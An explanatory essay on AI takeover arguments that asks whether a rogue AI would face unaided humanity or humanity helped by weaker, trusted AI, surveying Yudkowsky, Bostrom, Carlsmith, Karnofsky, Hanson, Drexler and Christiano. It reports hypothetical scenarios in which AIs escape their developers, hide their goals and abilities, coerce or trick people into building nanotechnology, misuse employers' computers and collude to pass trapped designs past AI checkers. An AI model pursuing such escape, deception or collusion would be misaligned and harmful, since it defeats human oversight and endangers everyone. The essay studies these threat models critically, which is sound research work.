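# Unaided humanity or humanity with weaker AI: the choice of opponent in AI takeover arguments

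## What does it mean to say that an AI could defeat humanity?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take lasting control of the world from humans against their will. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep such systems from doing serious harm, disagree about how likely a takeover is. Much of their disagreement is about the claim that a sufficiently capable AI could defeat humanity if it tried. This claim is as much about humanity, and what people will have at hand when the AI moves against them, as it is about the AI.

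### Takeover, misalignment and decisive advantage

The word "takeover" covers very different events. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), prefers "loss of control" because "takeover" suggests a single coordinated coup. In the outcome he has in mind, AI systems that have "gone rogue" become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. The systems may have fought and traded with one another and never had a common plan. He says an AI goes rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown or escaping from the computers its developers run it on.

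Carlsmith does not count power that people hand over voluntarily as lost control, though he thinks such handovers can make a later loss much easier. He pictures a spectrum. At one end, a laboratory keeps an AI in a high-security environment and uses it only for safety tests, but it escapes and wins anyway. At the other end, AIs already run the companies, the courts and the armies when they turn on people. A society with an automated army has far more to fight with than a laboratory, but only if the army fights on its side.

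An AI whose goals matched those of its makers would have no reason to attempt any of this unless they told it to. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or users intend. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) roughly defines a system as aligned if and only if it acts as its users or designers intend. Misalignment on its own is a modest problem; a chess program with the wrong goal, for example, plays bad chess. The worry is about misaligned systems that are also strong enough to defeat humanity.

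An AI strong enough to win is usually said to have a decisive strategic advantage. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI has such an advantage when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Other writers also apply the term to states and companies that control a powerful AI. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a topic page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, notes that domination may take much more than the power to destroy, since the winner may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which examines the military version of the idea, adds that the AI would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

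All of these conditions are defined relative to other actors. Katzke and Futerman write that "advantage is necessarily relative." The EA Forum page gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough to do so today.

Whether one side seems able to defeat another can depend on how much loss the opponent is thought able to absorb, as an exchange among readers of Bostrom's book shows. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group, summarised his condition as a big enough gap between the capability of one project and that of the others. In the comments, one reader proposed the American atomic monopoly of 1945 as an example, arguing that the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities at once and kept building. Another replied that losing a few cities would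 not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had just recovered from losing a large part of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing.

The size of the gap depends partly on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability. A fast takeoff takes weeks or months, and a gradual one takes years. According to Grace's summary, if progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks it plausible that in a rapid enough takeoff "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Katzke and Futerman do not expect a lead to be decisive if capability improves gradually, because other states could then run their own projects and keep rough parity.

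Speed also affects how much weaker AI the defenders can use when the attack comes. Weaker systems have time to spread through industry, armed forces and computer security over several years, but very little time to do so over several weeks.

### Five possible opponents

The opponent with which an argument compares the superhuman AI is its baseline. Writers often describe the attacker at length (its speed, the number of its copies, its skill at breaking into computers) and leave the baseline to the reader, who is likely to picture people much as they are now. There are at least five candidates, and they differ enormously in strength. From weakest to strongest:

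1. **One person.** This is an expert, possibly the best in the world, working alone. An AI could outdo every individual alive and still lose to an army or a government, since organisations routinely do things that no individual can.
2. **Organised humanity with today's technology.** States, armed forces, companies and scientific institutions keep the weapons and computers they have, and no advanced AI works on their side. This is the unaided baseline.
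3. **Humanity with tool AI.** Tool AI does bounded tasks for people and pursues no long-term goals of its own. It might search a program for security holes, or judge whether an action that another AI proposes looks suspicious. Carlsmith observes, in the second essay of his series, that work of this sort does not seem to need especially long-range planning.
4. **Humanity with trusted AI that lags the leader.** Trusted AI is AI that humans have good reason to believe will not side with the attacker or sabotage their defences. It may be a full agent that plans and acts for weeks at a time. It is weaker than the attacker.
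5. **Humanity with AI of equal strength.** If copies of the most capable system, or a rival system just as good, work for people, then the attacker has no advantage in intelligence at all. Grace notes that an AI could be far more capable than the rest of humanity put together and still lack a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties across society control its many instances.

In an aided baseline, humanity has AI that is weaker than the attacker's but works for humans. This could be tool AI or lagging trusted AI, and in practice the two would probably appear together. The boundary between the aided and unaided baselines is also blurry, because people already use some AI and what counts as "today's technology" changes each year.

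Hardly anyone would expect a lone person to defeat a vastly superhuman machine, and an AI attacking its equal would need surprise, better resources or luck. The dispute is mostly about opponents between these extremes. Some authors set the AI against organised humanity with today's technology, and others reply that the realistic opponent is a society with tool AI, trusted AI or both.

Even a carefully worded claim can leave open how capable the opponent's AI is. Katzke and Futerman describe the case for racing to build superintelligence as resting on a decisive military advantage over states that lack it. A state without superintelligence might have only present-day software, or it might have a million copies of a system one step short of superintelligence, working around the clock. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate these cases by numbering levels of AI capability. They find it plausible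 that a very advanced AI would dominate competitors who have current AI but not competitors who are only slightly behind. For example, a level 30 AI might defeat competitors with level 15 AI but not those with level 29 AI.

### Better than which humans?

The word "superhuman" also leaves open which humans the AI is being compared with. A well-known scale, which Morris and colleagues proposed and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, reserves its top level for AI that outperforms 100% of humans. It already places a few narrow systems there, such as the chess program Stockfish. The natural reading is that the scale compares AI with individual people. Carlsmith also uses the individual as the standard, defining superintelligence as AI that is far better than any expert human at basically any cognitive task where so large a margin is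 possible, which excludes tasks such as noughts and crosses. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write of AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", where "humans" could mean individuals, an organisation such as a ministry, or the whole species.

The researcher Richard Ngo gives a more exact measure in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He calls a system a *t*-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time *t* for the task. A one-second AGI has to match people at recognising objects in pictures, and a one-year AGI would beat them at basically everything. AISafety.info's *What is the t-AGI framework?* describes an extension to groups, in which a (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats *n* human experts working together for time *t*. Superintelligence is then something like a (1 year,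 8 billion)-AGI, which outperforms all of humanity coordinating for a year.

That standard is far more demanding than beating the best individual, but it still has only two variables. To describe the dispute over baselines, we need a third, the tools the *n* people may use.

An AI's advantage over people depends on what tools they have. Suppose a new program checks a firm's yearly accounts in one hour. An accountant with paper and a pencil needs forty hours, so the program is forty times as fast. With a spreadsheet she needs four hours, and with last year's version of the program she needs an hour and a quarter. The new program is still better at the job, and still superhuman in the sense that no unaided person comes near it. But a firm that owns it has only a slight edge over a firm that employs her and gives her the older version.

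An AI may be better than the best unaided person, better than all of humanity working together without AI, or better than people who use AI. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for another. A system could beat eight billion unaided people and do much worse against a few thousand who had a system nearly as good. This point was raised early, in the comments on Grace's post. One reader imagined an AI and a human competing to devise ever better strategies for high-frequency trading, and said the AI could hold more in mind and could evaluate outcomes and revise its strategies faster than the human. Another reader replied that the more realistic competitor was "a human teamed up with a narrow AI".

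### Winning a fight and starting one

In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He considers only whether AIs would win, and explicitly postpones the separate question of whether or why they would attack.

Carlsmith addresses the second question and lists what an AI would need before it sought power in this way. It has to be an agent, meaning that it makes plans, acts on them and understands what power could do for it. It has to care about outcomes far enough in the future for stolen power to be useful. Its overall incentives also have to favour the attempt.

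He explains the incentives with the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under another name. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how content she is with her current job. If the chance of getting caught rose to nine in ten, she might well decide not to try, even though her wishes hadn't changed.

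In an earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting a takeover attempt depends heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI can ignore the risk of failure, and if it has scruples about one route it can pick another, so even a faint preference for more power might be enough to motivate an attempt. If takeover is hard, the AI has to weigh the risk of failure and its scruples, and its best peaceful option looks better by comparison. A stronger opponent therefore makes an attack less likely to succeed and may also make one less likely to happen. Some danger remains, since an AI might misjudge its odds or care little about failing.

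None of this shows that humanity will have strong AI on its side when it matters. The aided baseline depends on three conditions. First, the lag has to be small. The lag is the time by which the defenders' best usable AI trails the leading AI, which is the most capable system at that moment and so the possible attacker. Second, people need good reason to trust their own AI, because AI systems capable of collusion, meaning cooperation with one another against the humans they are meant to serve, could give the attacker control of the defenders' equipment. Third, the defenders have to turn their AI's work into defences, such as repaired software and better-guarded laboratories, before the attack comes.

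## Which takeover arguments picture an opponent without AI?

The best-known arguments that an AI could defeat humanity come chiefly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Carlsmith and Karnofsky. None of the texts that made these arguments famous works through a fight between a superhuman AI and people who have good, loyal AI of their own. The writers leave it out for different reasons. Yudkowsky considered it and rejected it. Bostrom's definitions allow for it, but his story of the takeover leaves little room for it. Carlsmith measured an AI's power by what counts in the present world, and Karnofsky assumed that the AIs people rely on would join the attack. A critic who objects that people will have AI too has therefore answered only some of these writers.

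### Yudkowsky's fast mind

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early, detailed version in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argues that the fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and that no physical law rules out a machine that thinks like a brain but a million times as fast. Such a machine would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Yudkowsky then places it in "human technological civilization as it exists at that time".

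An obvious objection is that a fast thinker still has to wait for slow human hands. Yudkowsky replies that it would put all its effort into getting faster hands, and he sketches one way to do so:

1. The AI learns enough about how proteins fold to write DNA sequences whose proteins will do a chosen job.
2. It emails the sequences to online laboratories that make DNA and proteins to order. Some of them already advertised a 72-hour turnaround.
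3. It pays, blackmails or tricks at least one person into mixing the vials that arrive.
4. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
5. That machine builds better ones, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology: machinery that assembles things atom by atom and can copy itself.

He guesses that all this might take a week. He admits he made the story up, and adds that a mind with 19,500 subjective years to work on the problem might well find a better route. Once the AI has its own fast machinery, events happen at its speed, and people have lost before they can finish thinking that they should act.

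The opponent in this story hardly acts. People appear as suppliers and dupes who fill an order at a laboratory, deliver it and mix the contents. Nobody screens the sequences or asks who is paying, and nobody has an AI that could do so for them. Yudkowsky would answer that an AI whose path is blocked chooses another. That is a good answer to any single precaution, but a weaker one against an opponent that can block many paths at once, and how many it can block depends on its tools. The phrase "as it exists at that time" doesn't specify those tools, since civilisation at that time might already have AI only slightly weaker than the attacker.

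Yudkowsky told the story again in 2022, with fewer reservations, in an essay since revised as MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He writes that a capable enough system with a reasonable channel to the outside world "will not find it difficult" to gain overwhelming power and stop depending on human infrastructure. In this version, the molecular factory makes artificial bacteria that live on sunlight and air, ride the jet stream around the world, settle in people's blood and strike on a timer. Nobody resists, because nobody knows an attack is under way. He presents this as a lower bound on what a powerful intelligence could do, so finding a flaw in the bacteria would not show that people would survive. He and Nate Soares later made their case to a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

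Earlier critics doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and Yudkowsky notes that they have been quieter since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. His point is fair, but AlphaFold is tool AI, and biologists had it before anyone had a superintelligence. By the time he retold the story, humans already had part of the ability that set the attacker apart in 2008.

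### Bostrom's superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that our fate would depend on a machine more intelligent than we are, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves. The comparison pictures an opponent with almost no aid.

The comparison assumes that humans got their power from their brains. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts this in a review of the book, which Katja Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 8*, her reading group's post on the takeover chapter. Davis points out that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, without a comparable gain in power. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. One reader of the post argued that humans 20,000 years ago could do little more than chimpanzees, compared with people who have writing, machines and the internet. Another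 replied that early humans had spread over the whole planet, unlike chimpanzees. Both have a point, and if even part of humanity's power comes from its tools, we will misjudge the contest by comparing brains alone.

Bostrom's own definitions avoid that mistake. He lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI bent on taking control:

- improving its own intelligence
- planning towards distant goals and overcoming opposition
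- manipulating people
- hacking
- inventing technology
- earning money

According to Grace's summary, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds "the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization". The rest of civilisation includes any AI it owns, so Bostrom compares the attacker with everyone else and all their equipment, not with humanity as it was in 2014. An AI that could break into any of today's computers, but not into computers that slightly older AI had patched, would not have the hacking superpower.

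The weak opponent appears later, in the account of how an AI would acquire such powers. The takeover has four phases. Researchers first build a seed AI, one that can help improve itself. Once the AI does more of this work than the researchers, its intelligence grows explosively until it has all the superpowers it lacked. It then prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and, if it has to, escaping its makers' control. Finally it acts openly, perhaps first killing people so that they cannot interfere.

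Bostrom does consider opponents who have AI of their own, but his scenario needs an intelligence explosion fast enough to make their AI irrelevant. In a gradual takeoff, their AI improves too, so the capability an attacker needs rises as the attacker improves.

Summaries of Bostrom's argument tend to leave out the comparison between the AI's abilities and everyone else's. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's argument for a university seminar in Karlsruhe, states the premise about superpowers in absolute terms, saying that a seed superintelligence has "the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on earth" under its control. This version doesn't depend on anyone else's abilities, so a reader will naturally think of people as they are now.

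Bostrom also uses a measure with no opponent, the "wise singleton sustainability threshold." This is the set of abilities that would let a patient, careful and internally united agent without rivals eventually take over much of the reachable universe. He thinks the threshold is low and that human intelligence already passes it. This claim concerns how far a modest mind could get unopposed, so it is no evidence about how a mind would fare against an opponent.

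A discussion under the same post shows how much rivals matter. One reader worried about an AI that traded shares well enough to make trillions of dollars for its owners. Another thought the world would close its stock markets before it let a single trader become so dominant. According to a further comment, the danger relied on the AI being much better than its competitors. If other firms traded with AI nearly as good, they would take most of the same opportunities, and no single firm would gather trillions.

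### Carlsmith's measure of power

Carlsmith ties his definition of advanced capability to the present more explicitly than Bostrom does. In his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, a system has this capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that give significant power "in today's world", such as scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, and persuasion. He compares the AI with people who don't have AI, and judges each task by the power it gives now.

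Both could change before such a system exists. Being the best engineer in the world would give an AI a great deal of power today, but much less if every engineering firm already used thousands of copies of a system almost as good. The definition is still useful for picking out the systems worth worrying about, which was Carlsmith's purpose, but we can't tell from it who would win.

His later work suggests that he would not defend the simplification. In the essay on power-seeking discussed earlier, he criticizes arguments for AI risk, including his own report, which he calls "somewhat guilty", for paying too little attention to the choices facing an AI that might fail to take over. He also says he has become more interested in how AI short of superintelligence could improve humanity's prospects, for example by helping with alignment research, computer security and cooperation between governments.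 He warns that people will get this help only if they pay attention to the weaker systems' motivations.

### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky recounts the superpowers Bostrom describes, then argues that AIs could win without them. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs with human-like skills in research and planning, and that these AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity. No single AI in this scenario is smarter than a capable person, and the AIs win because there are so many of them.

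He gets the numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power it would take to train an AI able to do most intellectual work, and how much to run it. Training costs far more than running. Karnofsky assumes that a system arriving around 2036 would need 10<sup>30</sup> calculations to train and 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second to run:

10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> per second = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds ≈ 300 million years

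The computing power that trained the system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. By Karnofsky's count, that is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the American armed forces with their reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, which might bring their number into the billions.

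A reader objected that a company might spend almost its whole budget on training and have no money left to run copies. Karnofsky answered that a company with such a valuable system could probably raise the same sum again, and that as computing got cheaper, someone else soon could. The inputs are rough guesses, but a tenth of the result would still be a workforce of 30 million, so the argument holds even if the estimate is off by a fairly large amount.

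These AIs would begin on servers that people can switch off, so they would need somewhere safe to operate. Karnofsky suggests several ways to get it. They could recruit people, by persuasion, payment or threats, to rent property and computers in their own names. They could appear to be still doing their employer's work while using its machines for something else. If they already ran drones and other military equipment, they might defend a piece of territory. From a secure base they could develop weapons, infiltrate computer systems around the world and wait until they were strong enough to attack.

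People in this scenario have an enormous amount of AI, which runs their companies and perhaps their armed forces. Karnofsky anticipates the objection that this would create a balance of power, in which so many companies and governments have AI that nobody can bring down civilisation. He thinks this is a reasonable reply to many horror stories about AI, but that it doesn't help if the AIs share goals that differ from ours and are willing to work together. In that case, he writes, "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

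That sentence puts every AI on the attacker's side. When a reader asked why AIs with different goals should cooperate, Karnofsky replied that the question was outside the essay's scope. He added that he thought the AIs were reasonably likely to share goals or to coordinate more easily with one another than with people, since developers would probably build them all in similar ways.

He also considers a more cautious world, in which people let human-level AI use only a tiny share of the available computers. He describes it with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI could copy itself onto one badly guarded computer after another, with few other AIs competing for them.

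Karnofsky therefore considers one world where people have plenty of AI that turns against them and another where they have hardly any AI. He does not examine a world with plenty of AI that mostly does what people ask, since he openly starts from the premise that AIs coordinate against humanity. But readers who remember only that AI could defeat all of us combined may forget that "AI" in the essay means nearly all the world's AIs acting together. A single leading system would have a much harder time against people whose own AI still did what they asked.

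### A sudden jump would leave no useful weaker AI

Yudkowsky makes the most direct argument that AI on the human side would not help, but his 2008 chapter also describes conditions under which it would. Most AI developers would not want to build a hostile system, so if they knew how to make friendly ones, most AIs would be friendly and could protect humanity from the few that were not. In an even easier case, a single friendly AI working with human institutions could hold off any number of hostile ones. This would work if "we could pick and choose our allies", meaning that institutions could reliably tell friendly AIs from hostile ones and give the friendly ones power that could later be taken back.

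Both hopes depend on the first powerful AI being too weak to cause a catastrophe alone, and Yudkowsky doubts that it would be. He expects intelligence to increase in sharp jumps, partly because the distance between a dull person and Einstein looks large to us but is tiny on the scale of all possible minds, so an AI might cross it almost at once. He also argues that our ancestors' practical abilities leapt ahead even though the pressure of natural selection was steady. And a competent enough AI could suddenly seize much more hardware, for instance by taking over computers on the internet.

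His remaining argument is a comparison between AI self-improvement and a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out after about 1,700 improvements (1 ÷ 0.0006). If each leads to 1.0006, the process can continue without limit. A tiny difference in skill would then determine whether an AI gets a little better or far surpasses everyone else. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the ratio stays the same. If improvements become harder to find as the AI gets better, the ratio can fall below one and the process stops.

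He even describes a contest between near equals. One AI solves protein folding three days before another and gets nanotechnology six hours before it, which is enough time to disable the rival's research. The defenders lose even though their AI is almost as good as the attacker's. So having an AI that is only slightly behind doesn't protect them if some technology gives its first owner immediate and overwhelming power and nobody has prepared for it.

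Yudkowsky wrote that the jumps were "possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability", while admitting that he had no precise theory to calculate from. In *AGI Ruin* he adds the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go is unusually well suited to self-play because a computer can easily play millions of games. Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky says that developers could not get by with a million failed attempts at nanotechnology. The example shows that progress need not stop at the human level, but not that an AI could learn engineering or war as quickly.

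Yudkowsky also argues that designers should prepare for a sudden jump as a precaution. An AI designed to stay friendly through a jump should also stay friendly if progress is slow, just as a bridge strong enough for lorries will carry cars, but the reverse may not hold. This is good advice to designers, but it isn't evidence that a jump will happen. In the 2008 chapter, he says that if no sharp jumps occur, it should be possible to switch to a strategy of making most AIs friendly. His rejection of the aided baseline therefore depended, at that point, on the speed of takeoff.

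### Safe AI may be too weak to help

By 2022 Yudkowsky relied less on speed. *AGI Ruin* argues that AI weak enough to be safe would be useless even if people had time to use it. He compares it to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but would not stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

He counts an AI as useful only if it can perform what he calls a pivotal act, which prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He does not recommend this, and offers it only as a slight overestimate of the power required. To destroy every GPU, an AI would have to operate in the open world with something like nanotechnology, and it would be extremely dangerous if its goals were wrong. A much weaker AI could not stop other developers, so he concludes that "There are no pivotal weak uses".

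In his view, human supervision does not solve this. People could foresee every effect of an AI's plan only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that field. To succeed where they can't, the AI has to use facts they don't know, so they have to take its plan on trust.

This argument sets a very high bar, because a society might survive by becoming harder to defeat as well as by stopping every other developer for good. Neither repairing a million insecure programs nor screening DNA orders better would be a pivotal act, but together they could raise the takeover threshold, the capability an AI needs in order to win. People can also check some kinds of work more easily than they can produce it. A mathematician may take an hour to follow a proof that she would not have found in ten years. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote a reply to the essay, thinks weaker AI could do a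 great deal of useful work.

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argues against the suggestion that modest defences might be enough. He imagines people building "capped" AIs, which choose never to exceed a fixed level of ability. If these can neither defeat uncapped AIs nor prevent them from being created, they "cancel out of the equation". He compares this to dealing from a pack of cards, where the ace of clubs turns up sooner or later, however many harmless cards come first. Similarly, any fixed defence will eventually face an AI strong enough to break it.

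The answer works if the defenders' AI stays at a fixed level of ability, but defenders can keep improving their AI. If their systems trail the leader's by six months, they improve as the leader's do, and the defences can improve with them. The outcome then depends on whether the gap stays small enough, which an argument about a fixed level of ability cannot settle.

### Strong AI may not take the human side

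*AGI Ruin* also rejects the idea of setting several strong AI systems to watch one another, which people might try if weak AI is no use. Yudkowsky expects that in a world with twenty superintelligences that all want different things, "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

He illustrates this with two AIs. One secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and people ask it to design nanotechnology. The other secretly wants to fill it with paperclips, and people ask it to check the design for traps. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its design through. If the checker can verify that the commitment is genuine, it does better by approving the trap than by reporting it. Neither AI needs to like the other, or even to know in advance what the other wants. People can't join the bargain because they can't read a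 superintelligence's code well enough to know whether it will keep a promise.

But the bargain requires a very capable checker. Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligence would not be enough to verify such a commitment. In his alternative version, which needs no such promise, the designer's plans contain hidden code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. The checker must also be superhuman to see this code. We therefore learn little from either version about an AI of roughly human ability that checks the work of a stronger one. Such an AI could not be bribed in this way, though it might miss the hidden code.

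Yudkowsky has a separate reason to distrust AIs below that level. Once an AI understands its situation, it can hide its goals and how clever it is, so good behaviour would be poor evidence of loyalty. In 2008 he said that humanity could choose its allies if institutions could reliably recognise friendly AIs, but by 2022 he thought that watching their behaviour would not be enough to identify them. Experiments could partly settle whether actual AI systems deceive their users or collude with one another, but the essay cites none.

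Carlsmith also worries about AIs coordinating. He is more hopeful about preventing any single AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage than about preventing a group of AIs with different values from gaining one together. His worry, unlike Yudkowsky's, is compatible with weaker systems doing useful work in the meantime.

Yudkowsky argues against picturing the opponent as humanity aided by weaker AI. He holds that no AI is both strong enough to be useful and safe enough to trust, and that even if such an AI were possible, a sudden jump in capability might bring more dangerous systems before anyone could use it. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that there is no reason why a weak but decisive use of AI should exist. He does not measure how capable an AI must be to be useful, or how capable it can become before people can no longer trust it. If AI becomes useful well before it becomes untrustworthy,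 people could have AI that helps them resist a takeover.

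## Why do critics say the opponent should be people equipped with AI?

Yudkowsky left AI off the human side because he expected it to be too weak, too dangerous or too late. His critics think people will have useful AI before they face an attacker that could defeat them, but for different reasons. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could get far ahead of everyone else. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that superhuman planning would help much in an unpredictable world. An objection that defeats one of these arguments may not defeat another.

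### One project against a whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated "foom", a sudden burst of AI self-improvement, in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's summary of foom as a "fast, local increase in capability" that within weeks or hours makes one AI far smarter than anything else around. The word "local" matters most for the choice of opponent, because if one AI improves that quickly and the others don't, it faces people whose own AI dates from before the jump.

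Hanson tested the idea on an imaginary company, UberTool Corp. In his terms, one tool aids another if people use the first to improve the second. Sometimes a set of tools aid one another so closely that they all improve quickly. These periods of rapid improvement usually end soon, and Hanson counts no more than three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool believes it has found the next one. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself and use each generation of tools to build a better one, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

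Of the people Hanson knew, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying UberTool's plan. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that did this for years. In 1968 they showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Engelbart never suggested that he might take over the world, and his team came nowhere near doing so. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that they were held back by a lack of a few key ideas, and thinks that traveling through time to see a modern computer would hardly have helped them. He says most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small group of AI minds should manage what UberTool could not.

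Yudkowsky answered by pointing to recursion, meaning the speed at which a competitor's output feeds into its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped his programmers but did not change their brains. An AI that redesigns itself improves the designer as well as the tools. Yudkowsky's precedent was the arrival of human brains, after which one species pulled far ahead of its rivals.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than this exchange suggests. Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, and Yudkowsky accepted them all and added more. A leader pulls away when past wins bring the resources for new ones, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. Competitors stay closer together when they buy inputs from one another, share technical standards and learn each other's secrets. Hanson notes that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other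 form on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. He thinks this is mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

Hanson's point about leaks bears most directly on the choice of opponent. If rivals soon learn how the leading AI works, the people it attacks will have similar AI. But as one of Yudkowsky's additions shows, learning the design doesn't give rivals access to the same computers. An AI that seizes the internet's badly defended machines first may be able to keep others off them, even if everyone knows how it was done.

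Engelbart is only one example, and none of his tools could do research. AI companies have since come closer to a tight loop of self-improvement. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, says that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has written about 90 percent of its own code. Anthropic also sells Claude Code to the public, which is the opposite of UberTool's plan. A company can still hold back its newest system for a while, and how far the public lags behind as a result would have to be measured.

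Even if Hanson is right, an economy full of improving AI protects people only if the AI works for them. Karnofsky's scenario has such an economy, but the AIs in it turn against people.

### Services before agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has an answer to the worry about AIs changing sides. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that advanced AI need not consist of agents with their own aims. He describes it as a growing collection of services. Each does a bounded job, such as translating a document, designing a machine part or looking for flaws in a program, with limited time and resources. Together they might eventually cover every task people want done.

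One of those tasks is developing new services. Drexler expects AI research to become automated piece by piece, with one service proposing a design, another training it and a third testing the result, while people decide what to build. Progress could then become very fast without any single system improving itself. People could still build agents, but these would be one product among many.

Anyone who can build a superintelligent agent already has the techniques to build AI services of comparable skill, so the services should arrive before the agent or alongside it. A hostile agent would then face people with superhuman help in computer security, intelligence-gathering and weapons design. Drexler thinks a world that had prepared in this way need not fall to an agent that appeared later.

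An obvious objection is that customers may prefer agents. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a system without goals might do almost the same mental work, but a person would have to look at the objective, decide what it required and ask the system for each piece. An agent does that part too. AI companies now sell agents for this purpose, which counts against Drexler if we read him as forecasting a world with few of them.

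This objection weakens Drexler's point about order less. A system that could run a laboratory for a month could also answer one question about a suspicious DNA sequence, and people could ask it that question long before they trusted it with the laboratory. But Drexler shows only that defenders could have excellent services when they need them, not that hospitals, power companies and armies will be using them by then.

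### Other AI gets there first

Christiano wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) in response to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He agrees that AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He also sees very little chance that people would keep meaningful control of their future if someone had incredibly powerful misaligned AI running on a server farm, so he rates unaided humanity's chances about as low as Yudkowsky does.

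He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how such an AI would come to exist. He says Yudkowsky's story describes what would happen if somebody magically received an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it. In reality, he argues, before any system can design nanotechnology that overwhelms everyone, earlier systems will be able to do things nearly as difficult. By then, those systems will either be killing people in more mundane ways or have "radically advanced the state of human R&D". In the second case, the AI that can design such nanotechnology will face an opponent whose science is far ahead of today's.

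Yudkowsky's stories often avoid this by having AIs hide their abilities until they are ready to strike. Christiano replies that developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and that training selects strongly against any system that holds back. An AI that can design nanotechnology will therefore have had predecessors that visibly did something slightly less impressive. This argument is strongest for skills that developers train and measure all the time. An AI could more easily hide an ability that nobody tests, which might include designing weapons.

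Christiano also rejects the demand for a pivotal act, a single decisive deed that removes the danger. He argues that aligned AI can reduce the danger gradually by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating convincingly what misaligned AI might do, and using up the "free energy" that an attacker would need for explosive growth. In physics, free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. Christiano uses the term for anything an escaped AI could easily turn into more power, such as idle computers with weak passwords, profitable trades that nobody has noticed, or useful inventions that nobody has made. Shulman's "dry tinder" is free energy of this kind. If AI that works for people has already secured the computers, made the trades and patented the inventions, an escaped AI has to compete for everything it wants.

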